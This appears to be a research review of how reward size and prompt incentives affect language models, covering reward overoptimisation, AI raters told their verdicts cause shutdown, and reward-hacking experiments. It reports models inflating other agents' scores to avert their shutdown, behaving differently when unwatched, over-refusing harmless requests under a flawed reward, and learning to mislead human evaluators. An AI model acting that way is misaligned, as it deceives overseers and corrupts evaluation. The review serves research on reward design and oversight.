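Belotti and colleagues tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Each model did each task 20 times per prompt. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. Telling the models they were human participants made no difference either. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages alone support its conclusion.

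The study's design limited how much a promised reward could improve the results. Models already scored at least 90% on four of the tasks, and no response could exceed 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning. The study also tested only one amount, so it adds evidence about promising a payment but not about the payment's size.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offered five older models $1,000 for completing a task. The models rated their own motivation higher and, when they could choose between two tasks, picked the paid one 81% of the time, but their work did not reliably improve. Presenting the money as a possible loss instead of a gain led to longer answers and, for four of the five models, better work. However, the researchers measured quality with ratings by GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. The clearest effect on quality was a decline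 when the prompt described the task as meaningless or futile.

Money may be the wrong reward for a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups or adopting different policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. The researchers then presented writing and translation tasks as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three AI raters compared the entries without seeing the promises.

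| First prompt | Second prompt | How often raters preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promised an outcome the model ranked high | Promised one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to make an effort | Did not | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promised a harmful outcome | Promised nothing | 40.5% |

*Raters' ties are excluded.*

The first row is the closest to a test of reward size on the model's own scale of preferences, and its 95% interval is 48.7% to 53.6%. The second row is evidence against the claim that models always make their maximum effort, at least in open-ended writing. Part of the gain may come from length, because urging effort also made essays, grant abstracts and incident reports longer, and the raters tended to prefer longer entries.

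Incentives in a prompt can still matter if they change which action is best. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a study of manipulative behaviour in simulated situations, found that incentives had little effect when they only restated a goal the model already had. It distinguishes these from incentives built into the scoring, such as a penalty subtracted from the result. Telling an AI rater "you will earn $1,000 for a correct verdict" adds no information about the item, but telling it "missing a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a false alarm" helps, because the rater should then flag answers even when it is unsure.

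None of the rewards promised in these experiments was real, so the results can't show how a model would respond if it had good reason to believe the promise, or whether real compensation would make its reports more truthful.

### Telling AI raters what their verdicts will cause

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI raters change their verdicts when the prompt mentions consequences for the model being rated. Three AI raters labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the prompt mentioned no consequences. In the other three, it said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The experiment did not offer the raters themselves any reward.

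Most of the largest effects were on responses that were subtly harmful or misleading, which a careful rater should flag. The table shows how often the raters flagged such responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| AI rater | Benchmark | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 39% | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33% | 26% | 31% | 23% |
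| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 39% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41% | 41% | 43% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 35% | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43% | 41% | 40% | 39% |

On HarmBench, all three raters became more lenient whichever consequence the prompt mentioned, but the results on WildGuard are mixed. Gupta and colleagues report that stating stakes lowered the share of responses flagged as unsafe by about 3 percentage points across all response types on the two benchmarks. However, the average drop across the 72 results they list is only 1.6 points (2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard). Of those results, 46 show more leniency, 16 more strictness and 10 no change.

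More serious consequences did not make the models more lenient. By the same calculation, the average fall was 2.2 points for retraining and 1.3 for permanent shutdown. The prospect of deployment also lowered the share, by 1.2 points, although Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make raters stricter. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes these models avoid conflict. But they did not test an added sentence unrelated to stakes, and Salinas and Morstatter's results show that even irrelevant additions can change labels. All three conditions were also compared with the same baseline, so if it happened to be unusually strict, all three would look lenient.

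Greater leniency can reduce some errors. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of clearly safe responses when the prompt stated no stakes and 7% when it did. On a third benchmark, which uses ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 flagged flawed answers less often when the prompt stated stakes, but flagged refusals to answer more often.

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning in 4,560 judgements for signs that the stated consequences had influenced it, and found none. They conclude that reading a rater's reasoning would not reveal the bias. They may be right, but the search itself may have failed. The search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if none of these appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

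Newer models have shown more deliberate leniency in scenarios designed to tempt them. In one test in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a model scores the work of another AI agent, and a company policy document states that any agent scoring below a threshold, such as 80, will be shut down. The agent's true performance is below the threshold. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models inflated underperforming agents' scores to keep them above such thresholds. Some appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and change the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting other models.

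These scenarios show that score inflation can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary rating work. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving the consequences out of the rater's prompt, a form of blind evaluation that Gupta and colleagues propose studying. This is simple when the rater sees only a question and an answer, but harder when the rater is an agent with access to company files, because it may find the policy there.

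## Training experiments that change the size of the reward

Most experiments on training rewards vary how strongly the training algorithm optimizes a policy for a flawed reward, and fewer vary the size of the reward.

### Pushing harder against an imperfect reward

Later work builds on the experiments that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

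The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. They also used reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

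Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and $R$ the gain in gold score. These curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

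| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain has vanished | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1 for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gold score would fall back to its starting value only at about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-$n$ sampling is unlikely to go that far. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point.

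Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, so the peaks might have been elsewhere if humans had rated the answers.

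Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

### More pressure is not the same as a larger reward

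These experiments varied the amount of optimisation, not the scale of the reward. Multiplying every proxy score by ten would leave best-of-$n$ sampling unchanged, because the same answer would still score highest. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to make little difference to their reinforcement learning runs either. Most of those runs had no KL penalty, and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels the effect of rescaling.

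Increasing the reward's size matters when the KL penalty stays fixed. In separate runs that varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

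If the result holds more widely, a larger reward with a fixed penalty would move the policy further along the curve. This would improve a policy that has not reached the peak and worsen one that has passed it.

The position of the peak depends on how much feedback the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best gain that a policy can achieve:

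$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to justify a larger divergence. The achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6 and the gain by only about 40%.

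To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. A straight line explained only 57%. The rule still fitted well when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

In one version of the test, Aouad and colleagues weighted 8,192 answers per prompt by the exponential of a multiple of the proxy score. This approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty, and the multiplier acts as the size of the reward. The peak gain followed the same rule, which suggests that a reward model trained on more comparisons can support a larger multiplier. However, they only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

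Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO also degrades when the policy moves far from its starting point.

### Putting a limit on the reward

Fu and colleagues changed the reward during training. They started with Gemma2-2B, a small open model already trained to imitate good answers, and trained it with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Their reward model agreed with the recorded preference on about 70% of test pairs. An AI rater, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

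Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues then tested a gradual limit, which passes the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

$$r_{\text{training}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the training reward equals the predicted probability that the policy's answer would beat the starting model's. Moving from a tie to a one-point lead adds 0.23 to the reward, but extending a four-point lead to five points adds only 0.01.

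The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, after one epoch. The win rates correct for answer length because AI raters tend to favour longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Answer length compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Standardised by mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
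| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid of the score minus the reference score | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Policies trained on raw scores wrote long, unhelpful answers. For example, one user asked for a price comparison between a Caribbean trip and a trip to Las Vegas. The answer praised the Caribbean's beaches and resorts at length but didn't compare the prices.

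Clipping failed where a fixed ceiling helped, probably because the clipping limits depended on the average score. If that average rises as the policy learns to exploit the reward model, the upper limit rises too. Standardising has a similar weakness, because an answer that beats the current average always earns a positive reward, however inflated that average is.

Other developers set the limits in advance. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, and an adjustment to this reward encourages the model to explore different solutions. The method clips the adjusted reward to between −3 and 3, so the exploration signal can change each answer's weight only moderately.

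### Why large rewards can destabilise training

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. The algorithm makes choices more likely when they lead to more reward than the critic predicted. The critic learns by minimising its squared error, which becomes a hundred times larger if rewards and errors become ten times larger.

The critic's loss was much less stable with raw rewards than with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues argue that large, variable rewards made the critic's predictions unreliable, which led to overly aggressive changes to the policy. The sigmoid limits this variation, since a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. They also prove a limit that includes the KL penalty on each token, but at their settings it only guarantees a variance below one million, so the proof supports their explanation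 less well than the experiments do.

The reward model's highest scores were also unreliable. Its predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, but less well above that. The sigmoid flattens in this range, so the policy gains less reward from raising the score further.

GRPO has no critic, so a bounded reward should help it less. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can undo part of the sigmoid's effect. If every answer to a prompt scores far above the reference, the sigmoid squeezes their rewards together, and the division spreads them out again.

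Results on a second dataset were broadly similar. With PPO and raw rewards, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero, while training with the sigmoid remained stable. Under GRPO, the sigmoid raised Llama 3.1-8B's final win rate from about 52% to 62%, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw rewards (84% versus 81%).

The critic is probably not the whole explanation, because with raw rewards Llama 3.1-8B showed clear reward hacking under GRPO, which has no critic, but not under A2C, which has one.

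The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% also overstates how much the sigmoid helps a developer who monitors training, because it compares policies at the end of an epoch, when the one trained on raw rewards had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best policy reached at any point. It mainly gives developers more time to stop before quality falls. When the researchers continued training for a second epoch, the win rate held up with the sigmoid but declined with min-max rescaling.

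An AI rater, DeepSeek-V3, judged all of the wins in the table. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 200 pairs. They agreed with a different AI rater, GPT-5-nano, on about 75% of them and with each other on 78%. This gives some reassurance about AI raters in general, but it does not confirm the exact win rates, because the check did not test DeepSeek-V3 and covered only policies trained with the sigmoid.

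### The spread of the scores

Changing the scale of every reward often makes little difference. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) compared four ways of setting the size of the reward for a model that writes laboratory protocols and found that performance was very stable across them.

A reward model's accuracy can matter less than how clearly it separates the answers that a policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model scores three answers, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, which swaps the best two. The first model ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. Despite the swap, the second model's scores push the policy strongly away from the worst answer during training.

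In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training must be slow if the variance of these scores is low, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The minimum time they derive is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward model with more varied scores sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward did.

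Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Otherwise, a reward model could seem to separate answers well just because it used larger numbers.

This gives developers another reason to want attentive raters. In the example near the start, random clicking by half the raters shrank the gap between two fitted scores from 2.2 to 0.85, which cuts the variance of the scores by about 85%. If a bonus reduced this clicking, it might speed up training without changing which answer the reward model prefers. Normalising the scores would remove much of that advantage if all the gaps had shrunk in the same proportion, but careless clicking usually affects clear and close comparisons differently.

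### When several rewards compete

Relative size still matters when training combines several rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how closely GRPO's advantages follow each reward. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantages have a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* both propose normalising each reward separately, which makes both correlations 0.71.

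One experiment trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One English output scored 0.99 for readability. An AI rater preferred the trained model's translations to those of the original model only 36% of the time. Normalising each reward separately raised this to 69%, and raised the figures for two other models from 66% to 77% and from 53% to 89%.

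A large variance may come from noise instead of useful information. In another experiment, a policy chose between 50 options and received three rewards for each choice, with random noise that had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Ordinary GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, whereas separate normalisation improved all three. But separate normalisation gives noisy and precise rewards equal influence, so a developer who knows that one reward is unreliable may still need to reduce its weight.

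The right adjustment can depend on both the model and the task. *GrammarRL* (2026) scales two parts of its reward by constants that the researchers measured separately for each task and model size, because the natural spread of the scores changes with both.

Robotics researchers have had the same problem with bonuses for success. *Text2Touch* (2025) used a language model to write reward functions for a robot hand. An earlier method added a fixed bonus for completing the task, but the other parts of the reward varied so much in size that no single bonus suited them all. The robot succeeded only when the language model could scale both the success bonus and the failure penalty to match the rest of the reward. *Reward-Zero* (2026) tested three sizes of completion bonus outside language models, and the default did better than both the smaller and the larger bonus.

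### Larger models and a flawed reward

A more capable model might need shortcuts less because it does the intended task well, or it might be better at finding them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

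The simpler of two rewards scored each response only on whether it answered or refused the request. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. These values favour refusal whenever the model estimates that the chance of a request being risky is above one in three. In the training data, 36% of requests were risky, so a policy that refused everything would have earned slightly more on average than one that answered everything. A small penalty for each word also favoured short refusals.

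The improved reward also gave credit for using words from a reference answer. An AI rater, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how often each trained model exploited the reward, for example by refusing a harmless request. It also scored each response against one from the model before reinforcement learning.

| Model size | Hacking, simple reward | Hacking, improved reward | Responses that got worse, improved reward |
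|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

With the simple reward, the hacking rate fell by more than half between the smallest and largest models. Almost all of this fall came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The further drop of 0.8 points at 32 billion could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 320 items.

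Training could still make responses worse even when hacking was less common. With the simple reward, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. The improved reward raised average quality at every model size, but even the largest model gave worse responses than before on more than a quarter of the items. Yao and colleagues both changed the reward sizes and added the reference answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. They also tested only one family of models and relied on an AI rater, so the exact rates may differ for other models or raters.

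They then tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted a point for most other responses. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using three algorithms. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48–53%. RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others without dividing by their spread, produced 67–68%. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67% in the smallest model to 46% in the largest.

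Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resisted better because its normalisation weakens extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this. If one of eight responses contains the sentence and the others each lose a point, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.6 whether the bonus is 5 points or 500. Under RLOO, the advantage would be 6 or 501. But normalisation can't fully explain the results. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, DAPO uses the same normalised advantage, yet it did as badly as RLOO on the smallest model. The experiment also did not test a smaller bonus, so it does not show how much the bonus's size mattered.

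Limiting the size of each training step may only delay reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one epoch and zero after two. With a method that discourages large or unstable updates, the true reward was 0.39 after one epoch but still fell to zero after two.

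Deng and colleagues had more success when they restricted the direction of the updates. They first trained briefly on examples without the loophole to find which parameter changes helped with the real task, then allowed only changes in those directions. After two epochs, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53. The method needs some examples without the loophole, and they tested it on only one small model.

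## Training experiments that measure how accurate the rater stays

A rater can become less accurate during training without changing, because the answers of the model being trained change. Suppose an AI rater judges every answer correctly except wrong answers backed by an invented quotation, which it always approves. If 5% of the model's ordinary answers are like this, the rater is 95% accurate. But approval earns reward, so training may make such answers more common. If they reach 60%, the same rater is 40% accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same problem in image generators, where a generator that keeps changing can come to exploit flaws in a fixed reward model.

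Most experiments on this problem compare a rater's accuracy before and after training. Two also vary the size of one part of the reward.

### A word game with flawed overseers

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment based on the party game Codenames. A model built on Llama 2 7B saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A second program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it reached a bad word. The true score was the number of good words it guessed.

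The clue-giver's reward came from an overseer, a short program that estimated this score by comparing words. The researchers wrote one overseer that always estimated the score correctly and three that were flawed. The negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words, and the biased overseer underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue, so both tended to score clues too high. The lazy overseer ignored two of the good words and tended to score clues too low.

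The researchers then added an incentive to mislead. It favoured clues that the overseer scored higher than a flawless overseer would, and it had no effect when the two scores matched. They trained models with this incentive at strengths of 0 and 0.75 and tested each on 4,096 games.

| Overseer | True score | Overseer's estimate | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.29 → 3.29 | 100% → 100% |
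| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 4.00 | 43% → 25% |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 4.26 → 3.94 | 41% → 22% |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.40 → 2.30 | 49% → 66% |

*Each cell shows the result without the incentive, then with it at 0.75.*

The negligent and biased overseers were wrong in more than half of the games even without the incentive. Adding the incentive cut the true score by more than a third, but the overseers' estimates fell by less than a tenth.

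The lazy overseer became more accurate because the clues became worse, so a rise in a rater's accuracy is not always an improvement. When a clue matched good words that the overseer had skipped, the overseer scored it below its true score. The incentive penalised that gap, so the model learned to give clues with lower true scores, closer to the overseer's estimates.

In another version, the clue-giver listed the good words it was aiming for, and a second model, the critic, named bad words it claimed the guesser would pick first. The overseer only had to check these claims, so its tendency to overlook some bad words no longer mattered. With critiques, the negligent overseer was 91% accurate both with and without the incentive. Critiques could not correct the biased overseer, because it also misjudged the critic's claims, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 65%.

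Accepting or rejecting a list is easier than estimating an exact score, so the 91% is not directly comparable with the 43% in the table. The incentive's lack of effect on the 91% is more informative. The game may also make critiques look more reliable than they are. A commenter on the post points out that the best critique in this game always names the bad word that limits the score, whereas a critic in real work might raise a convincing objection to a correct answer.

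The overseers were programs with fixed flaws, so the experiment can't show how tired, adaptable or well-paid people would respond. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might mislead them in ways that this one didn't find.

### People judging a model trained on feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with people. They compared evaluators' judgements of a model's outputs from before and after PPO training, on two tasks with 250 questions each. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

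For the story task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on earlier human judgements of the same task. They trained another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

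| Task and reward | Wrong judgements | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Each cell shows the result before training, then after it.*

The models' own answers barely became more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had flipped a coin.

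Lack of incentive does not easily explain this. Readers earned $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after its training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Everyone could earn a bonus and its size did not vary, so we can't tell from the study whether a larger one would have helped. But readers had only three minutes for stories of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, and a larger bonus would not have given them more time. Wen and colleagues also describe faulty code that passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

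The programming bonus also encouraged overconfidence. Evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if their decision was right and $1 if it was wrong. Those who claimed to be 75% sure earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who admitted to being unsure earned $2. An evaluator who was guessing would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule and advise against treating the stated confidence as probabilities.

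A re-analysis has since cast doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic. They report that the code cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories. Training could therefore reward a persuasive argument but had little basis for rewarding a correct answer. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

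They then repeated the training for the general reward with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but it probably doesn't explain all of the original reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would also have misjudged the better-trained model.

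In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say cutting text short is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to mimic people who have no time to check a long text.

The evaluators made real mistakes, but on the story task they were judging a model that usually had no way to know the right answer. The effect would probably be smaller, or perhaps absent, if a developer gave both the policy and the reward model the full text. This problem affects the programming result less, since the experiment's code cut off only about a third of the problems. However, it also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to check.

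When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness improved and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was at least part of the cause.

### Planting a known bias in an AI rater

With most AI raters, developers know neither the true quality of an answer nor every bias that affects its score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. One AI rater scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. Another checked for a single feature, such as a favoured phrase, and triggered a bonus if it was there:

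$$\text{training reward} = \text{rubric score} + \alpha f$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. The combined reward stands in for a biased rater, and the rubric score for an unbiased one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the biased rater overestimates quality by an average of 0.01 if 2% of answers have the feature, and by 0.4 if training raises that share to 80%. To check the rubric scores, two of the researchers scored a sample themselves, and their scores differed from the AI rater's by an average of 0.095.

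The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. For each, they tested four biases, towards certain words, a friendly closing, self-praise and a fixed format. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training for quality would also reinforce such a feature.

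Training with some of the biased raters still improved the model's score on a health benchmark. The score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. It rose to 44.4 when the rater gave a bonus for a favoured phrase, but fell to 36.1 when the rater gave a bonus for self-praise.

For two of the biases, the researchers also varied the size of the bonus.

| Bonus | Phrase: hacking starts | Phrase: reaches 20% | Format: hacking starts | Format: reaches 20% | Format: reaches 30% |
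|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Step 133 | Step 139 | Step 316 | Step 171 | Step 311 |
| 0.5 | Step 91 | Step 93 | Step 301 | Step 171 | Step 311 |
| 1.0 | Step 70 | Step 80 | Step 262 | Step 169 | Step 312 |

*Percentages are shares of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature.*

A larger bonus made the favoured phrase spread sooner but barely changed how quickly the format spread. When directly asked, the model produced the format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for the phrase. A larger reward may do little to spread a behaviour that the model struggles to produce.

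The earlier start of format hacking at higher bonuses may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They counted hacking as having started once the feature was common enough among high-scoring answers and the average bonus had passed a threshold of around 0.1. If they used the same thresholds for every bonus size, a larger bonus would pass the average-bonus threshold with fewer biased answers.

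Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect hacking from training logs without giving the detectors the unbiased scores. An AI agent that compared early and late answers found hacking in all six runs. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed it in three. A friendly closing looks harmless in one answer, and only comparing early and late answers shows that training has made it almost universal.

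### Generative raters over long training

A standard reward model produces a score directly, while a generative rater writes its verdict, sometimes with reasons. This lets the generative rater draw more directly on what the model learned from text. It may also accept extra material, such as a reference answer.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of rater over thousands of training steps at ByteDance. On tasks where programs checked the answers, test scores rose throughout training. With a generative rater that had the correct answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. With a generative rater that lacked it, or a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, scores peaked at about step 2,100.

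These results suggest that access to the correct answer helped, rather than the generative format. When it had no correct answer, the generative rater compared each response with the best of several earlier ones. The standard reward model chose that earlier response, so its mistakes could affect the generative rater's scores. However, the researchers used different raters for different kinds of work, including maths problems, which have correct answers, and creative writing, which usually doesn't. The type of task may therefore also explain why scores peaked at different times.

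In the same study, the generative rater scored the policy's response above the reference answer on about 90% of newly collected prompts. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference, and that higher scores went with more frequent and more severe reward hacking. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and began training with coding and maths. Together, these changes raised the smaller model's overall test score from 37.7 to 38.8.

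*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats more directly for image generation. Human evaluators scored how well images matched their prompts. Switching from a standard to a generative rater, both with 8 billion parameters, raised the score from 70.8 to 71.6 for one image model and from 80.7 to 81.0 for another. Changing the rater's size made a larger difference.

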